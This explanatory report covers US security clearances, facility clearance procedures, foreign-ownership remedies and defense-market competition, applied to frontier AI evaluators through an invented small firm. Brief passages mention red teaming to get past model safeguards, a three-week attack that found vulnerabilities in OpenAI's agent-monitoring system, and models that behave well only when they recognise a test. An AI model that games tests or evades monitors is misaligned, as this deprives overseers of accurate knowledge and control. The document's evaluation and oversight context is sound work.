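# Security clearances and the market for frontier AI evaluation

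## What are security clearances, and what does a frontier AI evaluator do?

A security clearance is a government's decision that a person or company may see classified information, which the government protects because its release could damage national security. The United States clears people and companies separately, and a firm generally needs both kinds of clearance to do classified work for the government. Frontier AI evaluation is a much newer field whose practitioners test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with a weapon or breaking into computer networks. Some also check whether the companies behind the models keep their own safety promises. Evaluation can require access to secrets, since some tests need classified data and others need private companies' unreleased models and internal records.

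### Classified information and who may see it

Under the Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009), US officials classify information at three levels according to the harm a leak could reasonably cause: damage to national security for Confidential, serious damage for Secret, and "exceptionally grave damage" for Top Secret. The classifying official must be able to identify or describe that harm, and the information must concern a listed subject, such as intelligence sources, weak points in infrastructure or weapons of mass destruction. The government must also own or control the information, or have produced or commissioned it. Nuclear weapons data is called Restricted Data and comes under a separate law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. The definition in *Acronyms and Definitions*, part of the government's online code of regulations (eCFR), includes all data on the design, manufacture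 or use of atomic weapons unless officials have declassified it, with no condition on who owns the data.

A personnel clearance is a government decision that an individual is eligible to see classified information up to a given level. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), part of the Defense Department, handles most of this work. It checks people's backgrounds, decides their cases and continues to vet them afterwards (DCSA, 2025). DCSA's *America's Gatekeeper* reports more than two million background investigations a year. The Energy Department and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission grant their own authorizations for nuclear secrets. A "Q" authorization gives access to Restricted Data up to Top Secret, and an "L" only up to Confidential. A non-citizen may receive a limited access authorization, which goes no higher than Secret.

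To read classified information, a person who is eligible for access must also sign a nondisclosure agreement and have a need-to-know, which means that someone who already holds the information has decided that the person needs it for a particular task. Holders decide this case by case, so a Top Secret clearance for work on submarines does not entitle an engineer to see a file on warheads.

A facility clearance is the equivalent decision about a company and its building. DCSA's *Entity Vetting, Facility Clearances & FOCI* lists academic institutions among the bodies that can hold one. Until the government clears the company, neither it nor its employees may see classified material for the contract, even if the employees hold personnel clearances. Under eCFR's *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information*, a company cannot apply for itself and needs a sponsor, either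 a government agency or a contractor that already has a clearance. Storing classified material on the premises requires further approval, so a cleared company may have none in its own offices.

Sensitive compartmented information (SCI) is intelligence about, or derived from, sources, methods or analysis, which officials keep inside separate formal access systems. People must also handle it in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that the government has accredited for the purpose. Secure space costs money, which is hardest on small organizations. At a March 2026 meeting of NISPPAC (2026), a committee where government and industry discuss the clearance system, participants heard about an arrangement that lets small contractors and universities do secret and top-secret work on a service provider's systems instead of building expensive cleared facilities themselves.

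A 1993 executive order created the National Industrial Security Program, which covers companies. Its rules are in 32 CFR Part 117, available as eCFR's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020). The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence share responsibility for applying the rules, but in practice DCSA does most of this. GAO's *Industrial Security* (2026), a review by Congress's auditors, reports that DCSA oversees 90 to 95 percent of all US classified contracts and more than 12,500 cleared facilities, with fewer than 500 industrial security staff. The Information Security Oversight Office, part of the National Archives, oversees policy. In fiscal year 2025 DCSA recorded 815 violations that could reasonably have led to the loss or compromise of secrets, so a clearance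 does not guarantee that a facility is secure.

Part 117 leaves an agency free to give an individual access to the agency's own classified information outside the program. This matters for small groups of experts, because a government that wants a particular scientist's help can, in principle, clear that scientist without applying the company rules to the employer.

### Models, weights, evaluators and auditors

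A frontier AI model is a large neural network, and its weights are the numbers it learned in training. Training takes enormous computing power, but the result is a set of files. Anyone who copies those files can run the model and alter it, for example by training it to stop refusing dangerous questions. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish open models, whose weights anyone can download, from closed ones, which outsiders can reach only through a chat product or a programming interface. The gatekeeping problem mostly concerns closed models, because evaluators can download open ones.

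*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) counts a general-purpose model as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. An unchanged model can therefore lose that status as better models are released.

An evaluator is an organization, separate from the developer, that tests a model or reviews the developer's safety practices. Hurel and colleagues name several private evaluators. METR measures how well models carry out substantial tasks on their own, Apollo Research looks for models that secretly pursue goals their developers did not intend, and Irregular focuses on cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does similar work.

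Testing a model and auditing a company are different jobs. A tester gives the model tasks, or attacks it with prompts designed to get past its safeguards (red teaming), and records what it does. An auditor checks an organization against a stated standard, and may need to read internal policies, interview staff and find out how well the company protects its model weights. Brundage and colleagues give a good reason for doing both, which is that harm can come from a model the company uses only internally, and tests of the public product would miss it. A company whose model passes every test may also have weights that are easy to steal.

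Much of the actual work falls between the two. According to METR, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety group, finished a three-week attack in October 2026 on the system OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and they found several new vulnerabilities. This tested a company's internal safeguard rather than a model on sale. In October and November METR also published reviews of Anthropic's argument in two sections of its August 2026 Risk Report, where the developer of the Claude models gives its own account of the dangers.

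### Government secrets and company secrets

An evaluator may need access to government or company secrets, and different people control access to each. The law requires a clearance for classified weapons data. A private company sets the terms of access to its model weights, and by default no clearance is involved.

An evaluator might need government secrets to test what a model knows about nuclear weapons. If a model gives a fluent, detailed answer about how to design part of a warhead, an evaluator who does not know the right answer cannot tell whether the design would work, and the right answer may well be Restricted Data. Anthropic therefore went to the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the arm of the Energy Department that looks after the US nuclear arsenal. The work began in April 2024 with Claude 3 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share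 sensitive nuke info* (2024). Anthropic believed that nobody had used a frontier model in a top secret environment before.

NNSA staff spent a year red teaming the models in that secure setting. By Anthropic's account, they then gave the company a list of signs that a conversation might concern weapons development, written at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could read. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into worrying and harmless ones. To check it, the company generated hundreds of artificial prompts, ran them through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, whose experts checked the labels. The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the weapons queries in preliminary tests and raised no false alarms, although in live use it flagged some people who were only discussing news from the Middle East. Anthropic described the technical work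 as easier than sharing information between a security agency and a private firm.

The work also depended on relations between Anthropic and the government. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported the classifier in August 2025. Within a year, President Trump had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and the Energy Department was reviewing its contracts with the company, according to Salem's *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*.

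An evaluator may suspect that a model behaves well only when it recognizes a test. The model's answers cannot settle this, because an honest model and a test-aware one would both give good answers. The evaluator may therefore want to examine the activations (the numbers that pass through the network while it works), or retrain a copy of the weights and see what behavior emerges. This access exposes the most valuable thing the developer owns, but a commercial model's weights do not ordinarily meet the conditions for classification, because the government did not commission them and does not control them. A security clearance therefore gives an evaluator no right to access them.

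The evaluator needs the developer's consent. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that they can substantially influence when an assessment happens, what it covers and what the assessors publish. Even a government tester depends on this consent. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that the UK's AI Security Institute missed the pre-release round for a model called Mythos 5.1. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had given the institute's researchers unreleased versions and internal security information.

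Evaluators have built their own protections for company secrets, and these resemble the government's. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality. When a developer provides an unreleased model, METR gives it an animal codename ("playful-panda" is its example) and applies a form of need-to-know, letting only the researchers on that evaluation see the model's outputs. New staff go through background and reference checks and practice deflecting awkward questions. METR wrote these rules itself, and each developer can judge whether they are good enough, whereas federal investigators and the threat of criminal penalties back up a security clearance.

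The two kinds of secret can overlap. Information that a company produces for the government can be classified, and a model trained for an agency on secret data would be an obvious candidate. Some evaluations need both kinds. For instance, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* ordered a classified benchmark of hacking ability in June 2026, and a tester needs the government's questions and the developer's model to run it.

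Clearance requirements in defense contracting protect secrets, but they can also limit who competes. The law firm Whitcomb Selinsky's *Security Clearance Requirements in Joint Ventures* describes a 2021 Air Force tender for intelligence and surveillance support. The Air Force would not evaluate a proposal from any bidder that lacked a top-secret facility clearance on the day of submission. One joint venture objected that it was required to hold its own clearance even though both its members already had one, and GAO agreed with the venture. The decision did not change the rule for firms with no clearance. Executive Order 13526 forbids officials to classify information in order to restrain competition, but a clearance requirement can reduce the number of bidders without anyone intending it.

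Restricting access to secrets also determines who competes for AI evaluation work and who reports on what the models can do. The reporting matters because the public relies on evaluators for much of what it knows about these models. Evaluators with a government clearance sign a nondisclosure agreement and may have to submit their writing for review before publication. Those given access by a company accept its terms, and METR tells its staff not to comment on developers based on non-public information. Outsiders cannot easily check either group's findings.

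## How does a company get a facility clearance?

A US company needs a sponsor before it can get a facility clearance. It then files papers on its ownership, has its key managers cleared and addresses any foreign influence that concerns the government. It needs separate approval to store classified information in its own office, and the government inspects it for as long as it holds the clearance. The government charges no fee, but the wait is long, and a small company with foreign owners can get stuck at almost every stage.

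Larkfield is an invented company that serves as an example here. It is incorporated in Delaware, has ten employees and tests AI models for hacking ability. Its American chief executive owns 55 percent. Her co-founder, a French citizen who directs the research, owns 25 percent, and a Dutch venture fund owns the remaining 20 percent. The board consists of the two founders, a partner from the fund and two independent American directors. The Air Force wants Larkfield to test a model on questions classified Secret.

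### Finding a sponsor

Larkfield's sponsor could be the Air Force's contracting office or a cleared contractor. Under the rules in the eCFR, Larkfield must need classified information for a legitimate US or foreign government purpose, so a cleared AI developer could not sponsor it merely because the developer wanted trustworthy testers for its unreleased models.

The paperwork a sponsor submits depends on whether the contract has been awarded, according to Department of Defense slides on the procedure. Before the award, the sponsor supplies the tender's number and dates, the classification level and a copy of the form that sets the contract's security requirements. After the award, the sponsor sends that form with a description of the work and the contracting office's written authorization.

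DCSA decides whether a company needs classified access. Jones relays the agency's main reasons for refusal in *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide from a recruitment site for cleared workers. Some sponsors show no genuine need for classified access, and others cite a tender that doesn't require it before the contract is awarded. DCSA also rejects cases where the job requires only a background check or entry to a base. According to figures it published in 2023, DCSA rejected 53 percent of sponsorship packages, and the average package went through 1.93 rounds. A sponsor that resubmits a package with the same defects loses its place in the queue.

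A company needs classified work to justify a clearance, but it can't do that work without one. There are two ways around this. If bidders must see classified information to write their proposals, a sponsor can request a clearance for the company during the bidding. Otherwise, a would-be subcontractor can bid without a clearance, and the main contractor must then ask DCSA to start the process. Both routes depend on a customer who wants the newcomer enough to wait, which favors firms that already have clearances. An agency can also rule out both routes by requiring bidders to hold a clearance on the day they submit their proposals, as the Air Force did in its 2021 surveillance tender.

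A company cannot prepare by clearing its staff early. Under the rules in eCFR, contractors must request as few personnel clearances as they can and may not build up "a cache of cleared employees". An employer may start the process before a recruit's first day of work, but only after the recruit has accepted a written offer. DCSA can end a facility clearance once the company no longer needs access to classified information, so a small firm may have to find a sponsor again after a gap between classified contracts. A cleared company may not mention its facility clearance in advertising, except in job notices for posts that require a personnel clearance.

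An agency can instead request a limited clearance for a single contract if it explains the compelling need and formally accepts the risk. A Larkfield researcher could also become a paid consultant to a cleared contractor, which would treat her as its own employee for security purposes. She could read classified material only on that contractor's premises or on authorized visits. The Air Force would get her expertise, but Larkfield would still have no clearance.

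### The company's papers and its key managers

Suppose the Air Force sponsors Larkfield and DCSA accepts. DCSA then sends the company a welcome email, which starts two deadlines. According to Jones, the company's governance documents and forms are due by day 20, and the key managers' investigation requests and fingerprints are due by day 45, counting weekends and holidays. The forms include Standard Form 328, on which the company discloses its foreign ties. DCSA also asks for a chart showing every company in the chain of ownership.

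DCSA handles about 1,500 to 1,700 facility clearance packages a year and returns 67 percent of them as incomplete. Some companies send a staff chart instead of an ownership chart, or a list of managers that does not match their governance documents. If a company repeats its mistakes on the second attempt, DCSA discontinues the package, but the sponsorship remains in place.

DCSA has the final say on which managers need clearances, but three always do: the senior manager responsible for the facility, the security officer and the official who runs the insider threat program. All three must be cleared at the company's level and, barring exceptional circumstances, must be US citizens. One employee may fill more than one of these posts. At Larkfield, the American chief executive could probably fill all three. If the French co-founder had been chief executive, the two would probably have had to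 swap jobs.

The co-founder also counts as a key manager, because he can influence the company's decisions. DCSA may let the board exclude him from classified information by a formal resolution. Under the wording in eCFR, the board must affirm that he will see nothing classified and that his position does not let him "adversely affect" how the company performs classified contracts. He may not meet the second condition as easily as a passive investor would, because as research director he designs the tests and supervises the people running them. Larkfield might therefore have to take the Air Force project away from him.

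DCSA publishes no average time for a facility clearance. It issued 1,132 in fiscal year 2025 and had 247 cases pending, down from 307 and 482 in earlier counts, but Jones warns against estimating wait times from the size of the queue. In a June 2026 plan, DCSA (2026) set a target of vetting a company and its foreign ties within 14 days of receiving the package in 90 percent of cases, and within 30 days in the rest. Any required fix for foreign influence would take 45 days on average. DCSA is relying on a new computer system to meet these targets and plans to have it fully running by the end of fiscal year 2027. Its officials had earlier told GAO that the last part, which covers facility clearances, would arrive in fiscal year 2028.

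The managers' own clearances may well take longest. ClearanceJobs, a recruitment and news site, reported these waits for contractors' employees from DCSA's presentation to the industry advisory committee:

| First clearance | Starting the case | Investigation | Decision | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secret | 21 days | 59 days | 117 days | 197 days |
| Top Secret | 20 days | 97 days | 126 days | 243 days |

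More than half the wait comes after the investigators have finished. Other official figures for the total wait are lower. ClearanceJobs' *How Long Does It Take to Get a Clearance* (2026) reports 156 days for Secret and 227 for Top Secret in the first quarter of fiscal year 2026, counting only the fastest 90 percent of industry cases. The government-wide chart in *QPR Legacy Metrics (FY26 Q2)*, which also leaves out the slowest 10 percent, appears to show 92 and 205 days, so contractors seem to wait longer than other applicants.

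All of these are well above the government's goals. *What DCSA Actually Does*, another trade guide, reports averages of 109 days for moderate-risk positions and 220 for high-risk ones in late fiscal 2025, against goals of 40 and 75. GAO found that average waits for a first Top Secret clearance lengthened between fiscal years 2022 and 2025. However, the numbers are unreliable. According to the same trade guide, GAO judged 86 percent of agencies' data on vetting times inaccurate, a third of it by more than 20 percent. GAO's *Personnel Security Clearances* gives examples, including faulty counts for the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency.

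If Larkfield used all 45 days and its chief executive then waited 197 more, about eight months would pass before anyone at the company could read a Secret document. This rough estimate assumes that DCSA returns nothing and that the foreign-ownership review adds no delay.

DCSA can shorten the wait by granting an interim facility clearance, at its sole discretion. But its 2021 handbook requires that the company have no unresolved foreign ownership, so Larkfield would have to settle that first. A temporary Secret clearance for an individual also does not cover Restricted Data, so it would not help someone testing what information about warheads a model can produce.

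### Foreign owners

A company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) when a foreign interest has the power to direct its affairs in a way that could expose secrets or harm classified work. DCSA weighs factors including the size of the stake, the foreign country's espionage record, any ownership by that country's government and the sensitivity of the information. A company under FOCI stays ineligible for a facility clearance until DCSA accepts a remedy.

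A company can have foreign ties without having foreign owners. It may owe money to a foreign lender or depend on foreign customers, in which case DCSA can ask it to change the loan, find other income or separate the team that does classified work. An evaluator that earned most of its money from a foreign government's AI institute could face such requests even if all its owners were American.

For foreign owners, the rules in eCFR set out five main remedies.

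| Remedy | When it may be enough | What it takes from the foreign owner |
|---|---|---|
| Board resolution | The owner cannot elect a director and has no other right to a board seat | Any access to classified information. The board certifies each year that the exclusion still works |
| Security control agreement | The owner has a right to a board seat but does not control the company | Unauthorized access to secrets, and some privacy on the board, which must include a cleared American outsider |
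| Special security agreement | The owner effectively controls the company | A majority on the board. The owner keeps a direct voice in the business |
| Proxy agreement | The owner must give up control of its votes | Its voting rights, which cleared US citizens exercise independently. It keeps its shares and their financial benefit |
| Voting trust | The owner must give up control of its votes | Its voting rights and legal title to the shares. It keeps the financial benefit |

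Owners who give up more control can get their company wider access. A proxy agreement or voting trust puts no limit on the classified contracts the company may compete for, and the owner can keep a veto over a merger, a sale of the company's assets or a bankruptcy filing. Under a special security agreement, the company generally needs a further finding that its access serves the national interest before it can receive the most sensitive categories of information, including Top Secret, SCI and Restricted Data. The agency that controls the category must agree; for Restricted Data, that is the Energy Department.

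Because Larkfield's majority owner and three of its five directors are American, DCSA might accept a security control agreement. Even this would be a heavy burden for a company of ten people. Larkfield would need a cleared outside director who lives in the United States and has had no previous involvement with the company or its investors, which would probably rule out both of its existing independent directors. The board would have to set up a permanent security committee and report to DCSA every year. Larkfield would also need a plan to keep its foreign employees away from classified work, for instance with separate work areas and badges, and another to keep the fund out of its networks.

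A simpler remedy, a board resolution, might be enough if the fund and the co-founder gave up their board seats and any right to fill them. An investor who had made a seat a condition of investing could find that hard to accept.

Cooley GO's *Facility Security Clearance Basics*, a law firm's primer, describes companies that put their government work in a subsidiary set up to meet these rules. That makes more sense for a large company than for Larkfield, which would have to split its ten people between two companies. DCSA could still decide that the parent needed a clearance too.

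If the owners refused every remedy, DCSA could approve access for one narrow contract in exceptional circumstances. The Air Force would have to state that this access was essential, and the United States would normally need a security agreement with the owner's country.

The question of foreign control can come up again with each round of investment. If foreign investors gained control, DCSA could require a special security agreement or remove their voting rights entirely. A cleared company must report changes in ownership, and industry representatives told GAO that approval of an update can take a year. They also said that a facility can submit only one change at a time, which is difficult for a startup that raises money and replaces managers in the same year.

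### Employees who are not citizens

A remedy for foreign ownership does not make foreign employees eligible for personnel clearances. Contractors must make every effort to keep non-citizens out of jobs that may require classified access. The exception is the limited access authorization, which the Code of Federal Regulations allows only in rare cases. The person must have unique or unusual skills that are urgently needed for a specific government contract, no cleared or clearable US citizen may be readily available, and a senior official at the contracting agency must approve.

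Larkfield's co-founder might qualify if he had invented a test that nobody else could run. The Air Force would also have to find that no suitable American was available, and officials would have to approve the release of the particular information to France. The authorization could never cover intelligence information or Restricted Data, and he could not get temporary access while he waited for it. For most evaluators, it would be more practical to give the classified work to citizens and keep everyone else on unclassified tests, even if the best person for the classified work is not a citizen.

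### Storage and inspection

Once Larkfield and the right employees have clearances, its staff can work with the questions at an Air Force site. To keep the questions in its own office, the company also needs DCSA to approve its safeguards. Any computer that processes classified information needs authorization, and the company needs an employee with the technical skill to manage that system's security. An AI evaluator needs such a computer because the model has to run on a machine that can take classified prompts.

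Most of the direct cost comes from this and the foreign-ownership arrangements. The government pays to process the facility and personnel clearances, but the company pays to comply with the rules. Larkfield could have to pay for secure equipment, separate networks, staff training, an outside director and legal advice before it earns anything from classified work.

DCSA is supposed to inspect facilities roughly every 12 or 18 months, but GAO found that it carries out less than 40 percent of the required inspections. It completed 4,634 inspections in fiscal year 2025. DCSA officials told GAO that each extra year without an inspection multiplies the number of vulnerabilities they find by 1.5 to 2.5. In September 2025, 1,032 known weaknesses at contractors were still open. Most involved administration, such as security procedures, training and records of who may see what, and about a tenth involved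 computer systems.

DCSA asked for more staff in 2023, and its preferred option would have added 436 people in the field. The Defense Department office that oversees it adopted none of the options, saying the proposal lacked data and a clear link to policy requirements. DCSA had also given a remote center responsibility for about 5,000 facilities that keep no classified material on site. In June 2025 the center had 11 civil servants and 47 contractors. Participants in all 12 of GAO's focus groups criticized the center, citing thin staffing and slow responses.

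Jones points out that these participants were DCSA's own regional staff, not the companies the center serves. She also cites the agency's fiscal year 2025 ratings, which were satisfactory or better in over 99 percent of reviews. These ratings are somewhat reassuring, but they cover only the facilities that inspectors reached.

Larkfield would come under a regional office, because the remote center does not take companies with foreign ties. DCSA considers it a key risk for such a company to go more than 18 months without a review. If an inspection went badly, the agency could invalidate Larkfield's clearance, which would bar it from new classified contracts but let existing work continue if the Air Force agreed. DCSA invalidated the clearances of 24 facilities in fiscal year 2025 and revoked none.

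GAO made four recommendations. The Defense Department accepted all of them, and GAO still lists them as open. The department's August 2026 plans include a new risk-based inspection schedule. The department expects to finish its response to the staffing shortage by the end of September 2027.

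## Have clearance requirements reduced competition among defense contractors?

Clearance requirements probably reduce the number of companies that bid for classified work, and small companies are the most likely to drop out. But the requirements explain little of the overall concentration of the US defense market, which came mainly from mergers after the Cold War. The evidence on clearances consists mostly of interviews, surveys and one old set of figures on secret contracts.

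### How concentrated the market became

A prime contractor contracts directly with the government, whereas a subcontractor works for another company. According to the Department of Defense's *State of Competition within the Defense Industrial Base* (2022), the number of aerospace and defense primes fell from 51 in 1993 to five in 2000: Lockheed Martin, Raytheon, General Dynamics, Northrop Grumman and Boeing. These companies lead the biggest weapons programs, but tens of thousands of smaller firms still sell to the department directly.

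The department also counted the US contractors for each type of weapon:

| Type of weapon | 1990 | 1998 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tactical missiles | 13 | 3 | 3 |
| Fixed-wing aircraft | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Satellites | 8 | 5 | 4 |
| Surface ships | 8 | 5 | 2 |
| Expendable launch vehicles | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| Tracked combat vehicles | 3 | 2 | 1 |

Most of the decline came before 1998. The 2020 launch figure covers only Boeing and Lockheed Martin, although SpaceX was launching military satellites by then. SpaceX reuses its boosters, which may be why the department left it out of a category for expendable rockets.

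Companies continued to bid against each other for defense contracts even as the number of suppliers fell. The Defense Department treats a contract as competitive if at least two companies made offers. By that measure, competitive contracts accounted for 58.3 percent of its contract spending in fiscal year 2014 and 50.1 percent in 2020. More than 90 percent of individual contract actions were competitive, because small purchases such as food and grounds maintenance attract many bidders. For major weapons and equipment, the competitive share of spending was only 15 to 40 percent.

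The number of small suppliers also fell. *Statement of Moshe Schwartz* (Schwartz, 2026), testimony to the House Small Business Committee for an industry association, cites GAO's finding that 43 percent fewer small businesses received defense contracts in fiscal year 2020 than in 2011. The money going to small businesses rose by about 15 percent over the same period. The testimony also cites a Bloomberg analysis in which the number of small businesses fell by another 5 percent in 2021 and 7 percent in 2022.

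*Analyzing the Composition of the Department of Defense Small Business Industrial Base* (Bresler and Bresler, 2022) found a similar pattern in federal contract records. The number of small suppliers fell 23 percent, from 48,322 in 2015 to 37,294 in 2021. The number of businesses classified as small that received more than $100 million a year rose from 26 to 84, while the number receiving less than $1 million fell by almost a third.

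Clearances are unlikely to have driven most of this decline, because most defense suppliers don't have one. DCSA oversees about 12,500 cleared facilities, and Bresler and Bresler counted 52,597 direct suppliers of all sizes in 2021. Even if every cleared facility belonged to a different supplier, about three quarters of suppliers would have no clearance. Two of the 20 small businesses that received the most defense money were oil refiners, which have little need for a clearance to sell fuel.

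Their figures also imply that the number of larger suppliers fell by 23 percent, the same as for small ones. If the decline were due to a burden that falls mainly on small companies, the number of small suppliers should have fallen faster. This is only a rough check, since the counts rely on business registration numbers and a large company can have several. The counts also leave out companies that work only as subcontractors. Of 13,924 subcontractors that Bresler and Bresler found working for small prime contractors, 6,537 had no direct defense contract in the period, so a company that drops out of the counts may still be doing defense work.

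### Why the big contractors merged

The Department of Defense gives several reasons for the mergers, and clearances are not among them. Contractors merge more when defense budgets shrink. Deals averaged $10 billion to $11 billion a year when spending was falling, compared with $4.5 billion during the nine years of growth after the September 11 attacks. Low interest rates make acquisitions cheaper. New weapons programs are rare, so a company that loses one competition may not be able to keep its designers employed until the next.

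The government encouraged the mergers too. In 1993 Deputy Defense Secretary William Perry invited industry executives to a dinner that became known as "the last supper". He told them to combine, because budget cuts would endanger at least half of the contractors represented there.

The National Industrial Security Program also dates from 1993, probably by coincidence. Contractors had already needed clearances for decades under the arrangements it replaced, so the requirement was not new when the mergers began.

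*The impact of industry consolidation on government procurement* (Carril and Duggan, 2020) measures how the mergers affected bidding. It sorts 4.3 million defense contract actions from fiscal years 1985 to 2001 into 97 product markets, such as aircraft or guided missiles, and follows four deals: Northrop with Grumman, Lockheed with Martin Marietta, Boeing with McDonnell Douglas, and Raytheon with Hughes Aircraft and Texas Instruments' defense business.

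Carril and Duggan calculated how much each merger would have raised concentration in each market if nothing else had changed. Simply comparing concentrated and unconcentrated markets would mislead, because a company may win a large market share by having a much better product, and officials may skip competitive bidding for the same reason. They measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. Two firms with 10 percent each contribute 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 to the index. Once merged, they contribute 0.2² = 0.04, so the index rises by 0.02. If only one of the two firms sells in a market, the merger adds nothing there. These calculations let them compare markets that the same merger affected to different degrees, while allowing for lasting differences between markets and for changes that affected all of them in a given year.

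They estimate that a merger between two firms that each had 10 percent of the market raised the share of spending awarded without competition, or after a single bid, by 7 percentage points. It raised the share in cost-plus contracts, which reimburse a contractor's costs and add a fee, by 5 points. As a check, they ran the same analysis on a proposed merger between Lockheed Martin and Northrop Grumman that regulators had blocked, and the result supported their conclusion that the completed mergers caused these increases.

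However, Carril and Duggan found no significant increase in what the government paid. They think its buying power held prices down, because the military is often the only customer and contractors want its future business. They could not calculate the price of each item because the contract records do not show quantities, so they relied on total spending, later changes to contracts and separate cost reports for major weapons programs.

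Carril and Duggan studied consolidation among defense contractors, not clearance requirements, and they excluded classified contracts because the records gave no details beyond their value. Those contracts averaged 1.4 percent of annual contract spending. Still, their result suggests that fewer bidders don't necessarily mean higher prices. If a clearance requirement removes bidders, the military could receive single bids more often and still pay about the same.

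### Bidding for secret work

GAO's *Defense Contracting* (2012) provides better evidence on secret purchases. Federal agencies must normally open contracts to all qualified bidders, but they may limit the bidders when revealing what they need would harm national security. They must still seek proposals from as many companies as practicable. GAO examined about 11,300 contract actions that the Army, Navy and Air Force took under this exception in fiscal years 2007 to 2010. Contracts that drew only one proposal accounted for 84 percent of the money.

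This figure covers only purchases made under the exception, not classified contracting in general. Officials may not use the exception merely because a contract is classified or because the contractor needs access to classified information. The Defense Department spent about $13 billion under the exception in those four years, less than 1 percent of its contract spending. These purchases were unusually secret and may also have been unusually specialized.

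Officials told GAO that competition was limited because few companies had the right capabilities, changing from an established supplier was difficult, and the officials had limited ways to invite bids. The last reason is most closely tied to secrecy. But some officials may not have looked hard for other suppliers, since 12 of the 27 military contract files GAO reviewed contained no record of market research.

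Established suppliers have an advantage in ordinary contracting too. In an earlier review of contracts that were awarded without competition or drew only one bid, GAO blamed strong incumbents, overly restrictive requirements and the government's lack of rights to technical data. If a company owns the designs for a radar, the military may have to go back to that company for repairs whether or not the radar is secret.

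Two intelligence agencies used the exception for all their contracting and still reported fairly high levels of competition. Both had secure systems that listed companies, their skills and available contracts. Nextgov's *Resource centers boost competition for secret contracts* (2012) describes the one at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs US spy satellites. About 1,200 registered companies could use it, and all of them already had clearances and cleared staff.

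Secrecy and competition can therefore coexist if enough companies have clearances and can find out what the government wants to buy. But the system does not help companies that are still trying to gain access. The claim is also hard to check, because the agencies supplied their own figures and three defense intelligence agencies are exempt from reporting to the federal contract database.

### How clearances can keep companies out

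Four officers at the Naval Postgraduate School studied the process from the applicant's side in *Industrial Security as A Barrier to Non-Traditional Vendor Participation* (Astafan, Browning and colleagues, 2023). They interviewed people from seven government bodies and eight companies. The companies ranged from five to 80,000 employees and included Anduril, a maker of autonomous weapons and military software. They also mapped each step a first-time applicant must take and asked security specialists to check the map.

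The officers found 11 main procedures, with instructions spread over 18 guides on four websites. Applicants struggled with official jargon and with the requirement to have classified work before they could get a clearance. Many small companies ended up working for larger contractors that already had a clearance. The officers estimated that their proposed changes, such as letting managers submit fingerprints earlier, could save 40 to 65 business days.

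The study explains well how the process discourages applicants, but it cannot show how many applicants the process keeps out. A Defense Department innovation office sponsored the topic after hearing complaints from small businesses, and two of the eight companies sell access to secure workspace. The officers spoke to some companies that had given up, which helps, but had no comparison group of similar companies that never needed a clearance.

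#### Fixed costs

A small company has fewer contracts over which to spread the cost of compliance. Astafan and colleagues put the average salary of a facility security officer at about $86,000 a year, which is $8,600 per employee at a company of ten and $86 at a company of 1,000 that could manage with one officer. A very small company can avoid the extra salary by giving the job to its chief executive, who then has less time to run the business.

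The officers' estimate for office space looks wrong. They give a rent of $38 per square foot and a total of $456,000 a year for 1,000 square feet. They seem to have multiplied by 12, but office rents in the United States are normally quoted per year, which would make the total $38,000. A room for classified work would cost more than an ordinary office, though, and Schwartz told Congress that many small businesses cannot afford to build or maintain a SCIF.

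#### Delay

According to Bresler and Bresler, most defense tenders close within 21 days of publication, so a company without a clearance cannot get one in time if the tender requires it at submission. Even if the agency will wait, a startup may run out of money before it is cleared, whereas a large contractor has income from other contracts.

#### Cleared workers

The wait also makes people who already have clearances more valuable. Suppose a company pays an engineer $150,000 a year and has no unclassified work for her. If she waits the average 197 days for a Secret clearance, the company spends about $81,000 before she can start. The company would have reason to offer a good deal more to someone who could start at once.

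Clearance requirements favor large contractors. Despite the ban on stockpiling cleared employees, a company with dozens of classified contracts can move an engineer from a project that is ending to one that is beginning. A small company with a single contract has no other classified work to give its engineer when that contract ends. If a small company waits months for an employee's clearance, a larger rival can then hire her away with a better offer, since she generally remains eligible when she moves to another cleared employer.

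It is hard to establish how much more cleared workers earn because of their clearances. Many are experienced engineers or intelligence specialists who would be well paid anyway, so comparing their average pay with everyone else's would exaggerate the effect. Defense companies also struggle to find skilled workers for jobs that need no clearance. The Department of Defense reports shortages throughout manufacturing and says workers who leave when a contract ends are hard to win back.

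#### Working for larger contractors

A small company can use a prime contractor's clearance, premises and contacts while it waits for its own. Schwartz regards subcontracting as a good way for small companies to enter the defense market. He told Congress that small businesses often receive 55 to 60 percent of subcontracts, and that one prime contractor works with more than 8,500 small businesses.

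Astafan and colleagues are more critical, arguing that the arrangement makes small companies dependent and discourages independent innovation. They also see sponsorship as the government's job and object to leaving it to profit-seeking companies. A prime contractor has much more reason to sponsor a supplier it needs than to help a future competitor. Subcontracting can therefore keep many small companies in business without producing many new bidders for the main contract.

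#### Seeing what the government wants

Companies can compete only for contracts they know about. In *Challenges to Doing Business with the Department of Defense* (2011), a published House Armed Services Committee hearing, Heidi Jacobus described how she started Cybernet Systems. She was a researcher with no defense background when she found her own topic in a book of Defense Department research requests at a university library. She submitted a proposal and won. Twenty years later the company had 60 employees, and the Army was using its ammunition-sorting machine in Kuwait.

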